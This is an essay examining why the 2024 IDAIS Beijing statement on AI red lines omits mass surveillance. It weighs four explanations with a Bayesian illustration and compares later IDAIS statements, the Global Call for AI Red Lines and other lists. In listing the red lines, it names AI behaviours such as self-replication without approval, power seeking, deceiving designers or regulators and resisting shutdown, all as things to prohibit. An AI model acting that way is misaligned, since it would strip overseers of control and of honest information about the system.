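# Surveillance in AI red-line statements signed by Chinese scientists

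## The statements, the people who sign them and the question

Since October 2023, senior AI scientists from China and the West have met five times as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), issuing a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI each time. The best known is the Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024). It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do, from copying itself without human approval to carrying out damaging cyberattacks. The list does not include mass surveillance, which is the monitoring of whole populations or public spaces without suspicion of specific individuals.

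Broader campaigns mention surveillance, but the Beijing statement does not. One possible explanation is that the organisers dropped the subject to get Chinese signatures, because the Chinese state watches its population on a large scale. This may be right, but it combines two separate claims. It also has to account for the fact that several of the same Chinese scientists later signed an appeal whose organisers give a ban on mass surveillance as an example of what they have in mind.

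### What a red line is

The organisers of that appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, define a red line in their website's FAQ as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". By that definition, a law that lets the police use face recognition with a judge's permission regulates surveillance but doesn't draw a red line against it, because it still allows the use in some circumstances.

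A use red line prohibits people, companies or states from doing certain things with AI, while a behaviour red line prohibits an AI system itself from doing, or being able to do, certain things, whoever gives the orders. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors illustrate both with surveillance in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). Their example for use is the European Union's AI Act, which restricts how people may employ AI-based video surveillance, and their example for behaviour is an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request.

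Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce use and behaviour red lines differently. The authorities would typically punish violations of a use red line afterwards, as with most rules on human conduct. With a behaviour red line, they could also step in beforehand, through design requirements, licensing or certification, and make the developer show that the system won't cross the line. Russell and his co-authors compare this with aviation and nuclear power.

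A red line on surveillance can restrict either how people use AI or how AI systems behave, and the wording determines who has to give something up. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives both versions. Its use version bars anyone from deploying AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is technically capable of it. Its behaviour version would require developers to build AI systems that cannot conduct public surveillance even when a user tells them to. Either version would constrain a government with a large camera network. The behaviour version in the World Economic Forum article is milder, since it covers only "unauthorized and improper" monitoring of third parties, and a state can authorise its own monitoring. Anyone who asks whether a Chinese scientist would sign "a red line on surveillance"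 has to say which version they mean.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue. Russell and Bengio work in the West, while Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. All four also attended the fifth meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

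| Meeting | Date and venue | Hosts and partners | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and safety research for advanced AI |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
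| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In the first statement, from Oxford, the signatories recommended "clear red lines" and wanted any system that crossed one shut down at once, along with all its copies. They didn't specify the lines in the statement, which appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Participants at the Beijing meeting did so in a list that they called non-exhaustive and promised to build on at later dialogues.

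The later meetings mostly covered the same dangers in more depth. In Venice the scientists asked developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. In Shanghai, according to the IDAIS website, they called for global red lines that an international body could help to verify. In London they addressed the threat from hackers and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in Chinese and English, including its forecast that people with minimal technical capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. None of the five meetings took civil liberties as its theme.

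The Safe AI Forum runs the series. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it after helping to develop the first dialogue. It began inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It is a US non-profit and takes no money from corporate AI labs. *Our mission* states its purpose as global coordination "that minimizes extreme AI risks". An organisation with that mission would plausibly produce a list of extreme risks with or without Chinese participants.

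### Unofficial, but close to government

IDAIS is not a negotiation between states, and its statements bind nobody. Diplomats have a term for this sort of meeting, "track II", in which people from rival countries talk in a personal capacity, though they may have links to their governments. The usual comparison is with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, draws it at length, writing as a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting. (He also puts the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, which was in fact the site of the British government's AI Safety Summit a few weeks later.)

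IDAIS is now one of many track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, has counted 12, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a September 2026 piece by Kimmel, a former US diplomat. Official talks have been much more limited. Presidents Trump and Xi announced a government dialogue on AI safety in May 2026, but Kimmel found that details were still scant as their next summit approached.

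"Unofficial" needs some qualification on the Chinese side. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to running such events, on the same day as the Oxford statement. They expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than their American counterparts, and add that this "may limit what Chinese participants can say". This is a general expectation and doesn't mention surveillance. A few months later, Heide helped organise the second dialogue, in Beijing. Its co-host was the Beijing Academy of AI, which the guide describes as a quasi-government organisation with funding from the central government and the city of Beijing.

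On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account in FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times saw the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. After Venice, The New York Times noted that some of the Chinese institutions involved are state-funded and advise the government, in a passage excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials.

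This closeness gives Chinese participants a reason to avoid a subject that would embarrass their hosts. It also gives the statements much of their value, because a red line has some chance of becoming policy if Chinese officials have heard about it from their own leading scientists.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call is a public appeal from civil society groups, not a statement from a closed meeting of scientists. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran it together. Russell founded the last of these, which had also been a partner in the first IDAIS meeting, so the two efforts share some people.

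The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. The organisers have two outcomes in mind for the end of the process, according to the FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the French version of the campaign page. One is a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations. The other is a joint statement by ministers of willing states to start work on a binding treaty.

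For the surveillance question, the most important point is that the signatories had to agree on very little. The text they signed contains a demand for red lines but no list of them. Mass surveillance appears in the FAQ, beside social scoring (rating people on their general conduct in ways that affect how they are treated), as an example that nobody was asked to endorse. The organisers say that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views. The current version of the FAQ refers to events of 2026, so they have also kept editing it.

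### Four Chinese signatories

Four names from China recur in what follows. All four signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call.

- **Andrew Yao** is China's only Turing Award winner and dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua.
- **Ya-Qin Zhang**, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.
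- **Xue Lan**, a policy scholar and not a computer scientist, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.
- **Zeng Yi**, whose name some documents give as Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

They are establishment figures rather than dissidents, but they are not just spokesmen. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, count Yao, Xue and Zeng among the builders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international talks on AI safety. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter of praise, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China often serve as the main channel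 through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Academics can only play this role if the leadership trusts them.

Their worry about AI looks genuine all the same. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has proposed red lines of his own: Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue in a paper that clear ones are needed to head off threats to human existence. A scientist with these views has a motive to sign a list of catastrophic risks that has nothing to do with protecting the Chinese state from criticism. (A catastrophic risk here is one of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI.)

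### Two claims in one story

The usual explanation contains a claim about intention and a counterfactual.

The claim about intention is that the drafters left surveillance out on purpose. This is true only if someone considered including surveillance, or a category that would cover it, and decided against it. The reason doesn't matter. They may have feared losing the Chinese participants or just wanted to keep to catastrophic risks. An early draft or a participant's recollection would be good evidence, but neither is easy to get if the organisers followed the advice of Guest and colleagues to keep confidential who said what.

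The counterfactual is that Chinese scientists (here meaning people who worked in mainland China at the time) would have refused to sign if the list had included surveillance. No archive can settle this, because nobody wrote that document. The best available evidence is what the same people did when asked to consider something similar, and what they say about surveillance when they write for a Chinese audience.

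Either claim can be true without the other. If the organisers cut surveillance early on because they wanted a short list about losing control of AI, but Yao and Zhang would readily have signed a longer list that included it, then the omission was deliberate but the signatures didn't depend on it. If nobody thought of surveillance during two days of talk about superhuman AI, but a Western participant who raised it would have been politely but firmly refused, then the omission wasn't deliberate, but the statement could only have been signed without mentioning surveillance.

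If the organisers dropped surveillance because they expected a refusal, that is some evidence that there would have been one, since they knew the people involved. The evidence is stronger if they had asked than if they were guessing.

The counterfactual is also vaguer than it sounds. Only some of the scientists might have refused, and a ban on "unauthorized" monitoring would have been far easier to sign than a ban on state surveillance of public squares. The decision also may not have been the scientists' to make. The Beijing Academy of AI, a quasi-government body, was a co-host as well as a participant, and it could have objected to the item long before anyone was asked to sign.

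## Four explanations for a list without surveillance

At least four explanations could account for the absence of surveillance from the Beijing statement. The drafters may have dropped a proposed line on surveillance to win signatures (bargained exclusion). The organisers may have expected a refusal and never raised the subject (anticipated refusal). The forum may have left surveillance out because the forum exists to deal with catastrophic risk (mandate). Or the drafters may have been writing rules for AI systems, whereas surveillance is mostly something that states and companies do (form). The published text would be the same in all four cases, so testing these explanations requires other documents and other lists.

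### Bargained exclusion

In its simplest form, the usual explanation is that a participant, probably a Western one, proposes a red line on surveillance, the Chinese scientists or their hosts object, and everyone else agrees to leave it out.

This explanation isn't far-fetched. A consensus statement gives every participant something close to a veto, and a list of red lines with only Western signatories would have been nearly useless to an organisation that exists to bring the two sides together. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, three of the signatories led the co-host, the Beijing Academy of AI.

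If this is what happened, a draft or a witness should exist, and the lists a person endorses should vary with their co-signers or co-authors. One pair of lists seems to fit. Stuart Russell signed the Beijing statement. He also co-wrote the World Economic Forum article, which had no authors from mainland Chinese institutions and includes "No unauthorized surveillance" in its list of possible red lines.

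But the article's list also covers defamation, discrimination and AI systems that pass themselves off as human. It was meant to cover clearly undesirable behaviour of all kinds, not just catastrophes, so the difference in subject explains the extra item just as well as the difference in participants. A proper test would keep the subject the same and change only the participants.

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, Silicon UK reported. His comment is mild evidence against a dispute over surveillance, though participants rarely publicize disagreements behind a consensus statement.

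### Anticipated refusal

The organisers may have avoided the subject of surveillance themselves, so that nobody had to object to it. The best evidence that they might have thought this way is the guide by Guest and colleagues, because its co-author Fynn Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask participants to concentrate on shared risks and set aside broader disagreements, which they specify in a footnote as those about the role of the United States and China or relations between the two. They also warn that a country is less likely to engage with a dialogue that looks biased against it. An organiser who took this advice seriously would probably not put Chinese state surveillance on the agenda.

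Later research from the same circle shows how picking topics by the likelihood of agreement tends to drop the awkward ones at the start, without anyone rejecting them. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and graded how far the two countries' documents agreed on eight kinds of risk. (Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum.) Only privacy had weak overlap, and they analysed in detail only the areas of strong or moderate overlap, which they considered the most promising for dialogue. By "privacy" they meant the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal data by AI systems, not a state's surveillance of its population. They did the work just after the Beijing meeting, so it can't have guided the drafters.

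Anticipated refusal predicts almost nothing. It would leave no draft, no objection and no memory of an argument, and only private planning notes or a very frank interview could confirm it. Because it would fit almost any set of documents, its fit with these is little evidence for it.

The organisers may also have misjudged what Chinese participants would accept. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit in November 2023, four months before the Beijing meeting. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the declaration acknowledges AI's risks to human rights and privacy, though this is far weaker than a ban. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, which Zeng, a Beijing signatory, wrote with Guan and colleagues, is more relevant. It proposes that AI must not help anyone carry out mass surveillance or mass manipulation without consent, and notes that IDAIS had not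 addressed this. It allows exceptions with "societal approval", which a government could interpret very broadly. Even so, Zeng was plainly willing to use the words "mass surveillance" in print.

### Mandate

In their announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers described the Beijing red lines as a way to prevent catastrophic and existential risks. The two-day meeting was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the Chinese conveners, similarly credits the series of meetings with improving the understanding of "extreme risks of frontier AI".

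Guest and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping such a meeting narrow, which applies whether or not a topic might offend anyone. If the meeting covered every possible harm from AI, participants would have time to discuss each only superficially. They recommend concentrating on catastrophes from AI that departs from its designers' intentions, but add that other risks also deserve attention, including at other dialogues.

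The Beijing list also omits bias and discrimination, which supports this reading. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate agreement between American and Chinese documents on that subject, so Chinese reluctance is a poor explanation for the omission. A forum devoted to catastrophes would naturally leave the subject out.

If the mandate explains why the list has no red line on surveillance, surveillance should also be missing from texts on catastrophic risk that did not need Chinese signatures. Two bills in the US Congress partly fit this prediction. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it would outlaw as those that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* would fund methods to detect and prevent self-awareness,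 ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Neither the definition nor the list of targets includes surveillance.

Legislators wrote these descriptions of dangerous systems, so they are only loosely comparable to scientists' lists of red lines. Some experts in China signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, so it can't serve as an example of a statement made without Chinese participation, although it looks like a closer match.

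People can also disagree about what counts as catastrophic. Zeng and colleagues included mass surveillance in a list specifically about existential risk, arguing that control over whole populations lets one malicious actor do enormous damage quickly. So the mandate made a red line on surveillance unlikely but not impossible.

### Form

All five items in the IDAIS list are behaviour red lines. In mass surveillance, the AI is usually working as its owner intended, as when a camera network tracks everyone in a city. People writing rules against AI misbehaviour could easily overlook it.

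If this explanation is right, other red lines on use should also be missing, and they are. The Beijing list bans neither autonomous weapons nor AI in nuclear command. Chinese objections are an unlikely explanation for either omission. Siddiqui and colleagues record that the American and Chinese governments have agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions on nuclear weapons. On autonomous weapons, a spokesman for China's defence ministry said in 2026 that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. These official positions make it less likely that Chinese scientists would have refused to sign such red lines in March 2024, though they don't prove that the scientists would have felt free to sign them.

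Drafters who accept red lines on how AI is used seem to include several at once. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) has sections on lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, as well as loss of control and cyberattacks.

But the missing military items have a rival explanation. Guest and colleagues advise organisers not to dwell on military applications, because talk of national security makes people think about who wins. Organisers who followed that advice would have avoided autonomous weapons regardless of how they phrased their rules.

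Writing red lines as limits on AI systems didn't force anyone to leave surveillance out, either. The World Economic Forum authors wrote their surveillance line that way, and so did Zeng and his co-authors. The Beijing drafters also covered human misuse in this form. Their item on weapons says that no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and the same wording would work for the ability to "monitor whole populations". The form can explain why nobody thought of surveillance, but not why the drafters would have rejected it once somebody had.

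### Which of them can hold together

Bargained exclusion and anticipated refusal can't both be true of a given meeting, because they differ on whether anyone proposed a red line on surveillance. Most other combinations are possible, and some are likely. For example, mandate and form fit together because people who worry about runaway AI tend to write rules for AI systems.

Bargaining and mandate can also both explain the omission. Suppose a Western participant suggests adding surveillance and a Chinese colleague replies that it is outside the scope of the meeting. The reply is both true and convenient. Two people who were there could later give honest but incompatible accounts of why surveillance was left off the list.

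Mandate and anticipated refusal are the two hardest explanations to tell apart. The founders may have chosen to focus on extreme risks partly because Chinese scientists could discuss them freely. If so, keeping to the mandate and avoiding a sensitive subject were the same decision. The guide by Guest and colleagues contains both kinds of reasoning, a few pages apart, but never mentions surveillance in connection with either. Even if an organiser truthfully said that surveillance was out of scope, that would not explain why the scope excluded it.

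### How much an absence can prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how far a missing item should change anyone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one explanation seemed relative to another before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

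Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, apply this to people who say nothing. If someone confronted about an affair doesn't deny it, that is strong evidence of guilt, because an innocent person would probably have denied it. In an experiment, 325 British participants drew stronger conclusions from a politician's silence if the politician was likely to know the answer, and if lying carried a penalty. Nobody is known to have asked the drafters in Beijing about surveillance, so its absence from their list is much weaker evidence than a refusal to answer would be.

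The numbers below are invented to illustrate a comparison between two explanations, defined so that they can't both be true. Under "bargaining", someone proposed a line on surveillance and the drafters dropped it to get signatures. Under "mandate", nobody proposed one, because the meeting was about catastrophic risk.

If the bargaining explanation is right, the list is certain to omit surveillance (probability 1.0). The mandate explanation makes that probability 0.95, because someone might still add surveillance to a list of catastrophic risks, as Zeng later did in his own. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so a reader who began at 50% for bargaining would move to 51%.

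A named participant might say on the record that surveillance was in a draft and was removed because the Chinese scientists wouldn't sign otherwise. Confidentiality makes such testimony rare even if the story is true, so its assumed probability is 0.20 under bargaining. Under mandate it is 0.01, which allows for bad memories and grudges. The likelihood ratio is then 20.

| Evidence | Probability under bargaining | Probability under mandate | Likelihood ratio | Bargaining, from a 50% start | Bargaining, from a 25% start |
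|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surveillance line in the list | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% | 26% |
| The same, plus firm testimony | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% | 88% |
| The same, but no testimony after a search | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 46% | 22% |

(In the lower two rows, the probabilities and ratios are for the testimony or its absence alone, and the percentages take in the missing line as well.)

One good witness is far stronger evidence than the text of the statement, even for a reader who started out sceptical. Political scientists call such evidence a smoking gun. Passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to sustain a hypothesis, as a contribution to *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) explains. Fairfield and Charman (2017) discuss the wider use of Bayesian methods on such case evidence in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*.

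Failing to find a witness proves much less. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a cabin with no bear tracks in the snow around it. The clean snow is evidence that no bear came only if someone looked and nobody staying there habitually covers up tracks. A confidentiality rule has a similar effect to covering up tracks, because it makes testimony less likely. If it cut the chance of testimony under bargaining from 0.20 to 0.02, the likelihood ratio for hearing nothing would be 0.98 / 0.99, so the lack of testimony would be almost no evidence against bargaining.

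Testimony about a dropped draft can't help test anticipated refusal, because under that explanation no such draft existed. Other lists of catastrophic risks, written by people with no Chinese colleagues to consider, might help, because the 0.95 for mandate is a guess about how often such lists leave surveillance out. If half of them turned out to include it, the figure would fall to 0.5, and the omission would be twice as likely under either kind of deference to Chinese participants as under mandate.

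## What the texts say

The 0.95 in the last section was a guess at how often a text on catastrophic risk leaves surveillance out, and reading comparable texts is the way to improve it. Authors can deal with surveillance in four ways. They can ban it in the operative text, which is the wording that signatories endorse. They can offer a ban as an example outside that wording, where nobody has to endorse it. They can name surveillance as a risk without proposing a ban, or they can leave it out. The Beijing drafters left it out, although two of their five items might at first seem to cover it.

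### The five Beijing red lines

The five items in IDAIS's text come to this:

1. Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
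4. Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

"Power seeking" refers to an AI system increasing its own power, not to a government using AI surveillance to stay in power. If a city's police install cameras that recognise every passer-by, the police become more powerful, but the software doesn't. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the explainer on the OECD's site, uses the phrase in the same sense, as an example of a red line that is hard to test. An AI system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not be seeking power. The explainer tentatively suggests looking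 for actions that leave the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

The same camera network would pass the other four tests because it doesn't copy itself, design weapons, attack computers or mislead anyone about whether it could do these things. If an AI agent broke into journalists' phones for an intelligence service, the item on cyberattacks would cover it only if the agent worked autonomously and the harm was "equivalent" to a serious financial loss. The drafters don't explain how to weigh spying against lost money. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors give the threat to privacy as one reason AI systems must not break into computers.

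All five items have an AI system as their subject, but one refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which bind states, so an AI system can't strictly violate them. The drafters presumably accepted this loose wording to tie their rule to existing international law. They could have tried something similar for surveillance, because a weaker international norm already existed. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that calls for a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines notes in its FAQ.

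Most of the rest of the statement deals with enforcement. The signatories want governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems won't cross the lines. They also ask developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The only monitoring they discuss is by governments of AI developers. They say governments should have "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders". They don't mention privacy, civil liberties or human rights.

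### The other four IDAIS statements

The Beijing participants promised to build on their list at later dialogues. Three more meetings followed, where anyone who wanted a red line on surveillance could propose one.

The Oxford statement predates the list. In the text on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's site, the scientists worry about misinformation, terrorists getting help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems escaping human control. They come closest to describing a political harm when they warn that even aligned AI systems "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Chinese version is slightly milder, with "weaken" for "disempower" and "social mechanisms" for "institutions", though this may only be a translator's choice. The scientists also want AI systems to respect "appropriate norms and values", but don't say whose. They don't mention privacy, rights or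 surveillance of people.

The Venice signatories proposed three sets of measures in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). States would agree on emergency preparations such as model registration, incident reports and contingency plans. Before deploying models above certain capability thresholds, developers would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would fund independent research on verifying such claims.

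Privacy appears once in the Venice statement, in a request for "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods". These methods would let a state check a developer's test results, and perhaps one day another state's declarations, so the secrets they protect would mostly belong to companies and governments. The signatories also suggest giving engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. An engineer who refused to build a surveillance system could appeal to this duty, but the signatories give no examples. They also don't mention rights, though the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, among them.

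The Shanghai statement is about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. The signatories demanded safety assurance from developers, global red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The organisers describe the red lines as covering "actions AI must never take". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, calls them "behavioral" red lines in its *Special Edition* (2025). That term would exclude a ban on what a government does with a working AI system. Neither account mentions surveillance, privacy or rights. Both are summaries, which can omit a minor clause, so they are slightly weaker evidence of absence than the full wording of the other statements.

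The London statement has the most to do with monitoring people, and its signatories call for more of it. They ask developers of the most capable models to verify users' identities and monitor for misuse, and they would welcome cooperation with the police in identifying malicious actors. They also call for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout", in the text that Tsinghua AIR reproduces. This is the clearest reference to ordinary people's privacy in the whole series, but it concerns the side effects of protecting AI systems from criminals, not the use of AI to monitor a population. The word "surveillance" occurs only within "biosurveillance", which means monitoring for disease outbreaks.

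The London statement describes a threat from "non-state actors", a term that its English and Chinese versions define differently. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote refers to actors without government authorisation. A private company that ran a camera network for a ministry might therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Neither definition covers a state's own surveillance. The topic of the meeting is enough to explain this, since the participants had come to discuss hackers and bioterrorists.

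Neither the Venice nor the London signatories added a sixth red line, and the two accounts of Shanghai don't mention one. (The term "red line" doesn't appear in the London statement.) If the participants had been willing to broaden the list and had objected only to surveillance, they could easily have found other additions. A rule that keeps AI away from nuclear launch decisions was an obvious candidate after the American and Chinese leaders agreed on that principle in 2024, but the participants didn't add it. One would expect the same lack of additions from a forum that sticks to a narrow subject, so it is mild evidence against an objection to surveillance in particular.

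### The Global Call and its FAQ

The operative text of the Global Call is only a few paragraphs long. It lists dangers that AI could make worse, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", but does not mention surveillance. Mass surveillance could count as a human rights violation, but a signatory could have many other violations in mind instead.

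The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines write that red lines "should build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". The Call's FAQ names these frameworks, starting with the UNESCO recommendation and its ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. One could argue from these two passages that the signatories have asked governments to enforce that ban.

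That would be a stretch, because the same sentence makes "advanced AI providers" accountable, not police forces or ministries, and a signatory could agree to build on existing frameworks in general without accepting every item in them. But the organisers took the surveillance example from a text that all 193 UNESCO member states, including China, had adopted.

The organisers also describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and their examples as boundaries that could win broad international consensus. This suggests they didn't expect a mention of mass surveillance to deter Chinese supporters, at least in a FAQ.

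In October 2025, a few weeks after the launch, the FAQ contained eight examples:

- AI authority over nuclear launches
- lethal autonomous weapons
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pose as humans
- the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- help with weapons of mass destruction
- self-replication without human authorisation
- AI systems that nobody can shut down after losing control of them

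By mid-2026 there were ten. The organisers had added the safety of children and superhuman persuasion of large populations, and had expanded the example on cyberattacks into a detailed list of minimum prohibitions. They left the surveillance example exactly as it was, word for word. They neither softened it as the campaign sought diplomatic support nor gave it the detail that they gave to cyberattacks. (Surveillance was not among the six areas that, by their account, came up at every one of their workshops.)

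The 2026 version mentions surveillance in two other answers, the one with the passage on UNESCO and one that must have been added, because it concerns a dispute from early 2026. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either restriction. The organisers cite this as evidence that red lines are achievable. The FAQ's only current dispute over surveillance is between an American company and the American government, which makes it harder to see the subject as veiled criticism of China.

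The organisers now sort the ten examples into six uses, including surveillance, and four behaviours. The sources they credit for individual examples also differ between the two groups. For uses, they credit governments, naming the United States and China for the red line on nuclear weapons and UNESCO's member states for the one on surveillance. For behaviours, they credit experts and civil society. They attribute the red line on self-replication to "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", clearly meaning IDAIS, and the one on shutting systems down to the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text supported by hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations. By the organisers' account, then, diplomats had already dealt with surveillance, while scientists worked separately on runaway AI.

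### Broader lists and the founders of IDAIS

Two of the four IDAIS founders, Russell and Bengio, have put their names to broader texts elsewhere. The other two, Yao and Zhang, neither contributed to the World Economic Forum article nor signed the Elders' declaration discussed below.

Russell's article for the World Economic Forum refers to the Beijing statement as a forerunner, and three of its nine items closely resemble Beijing items: self-replication, breaking into computers and advice on weapons of mass destruction. It omits the Beijing items on power seeking and deception of regulators, and adds six about harm to individuals, including unauthorised surveillance and the disclosure of private information.

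Russell and his co-authors stress that they aren't advocating any of the items on their list as regulation, and that some fail their own tests for a good red line. Those tests are that people can define and measure the behaviour clearly, that it is obviously unacceptable, and that the rule applies in the same way everywhere. They identify problems with the items on weapons advice, defamation and discrimination. They don't discuss whether the surveillance item meets the tests, although a ban on "unauthorized" monitoring would seem to vary between countries, as their line on defamation does.

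The explainer on the OECD's site gives red lines a wider purpose than IDAIS does. In its definition, they exist to protect "the survival, security, and liberty of humankind". Surveillance fits naturally within this definition because it includes liberty. It is the explainer's first example of both a use red line and a behaviour red line.

Bengio and Russell both signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration from a group of former presidents and other senior figures. It names three urgent areas: peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment. Under the second, the signatories write that AI systems "are enabling mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties". They describe this as already happening but don't propose a ban, so the declaration names surveillance as a risk without drawing a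 red line.

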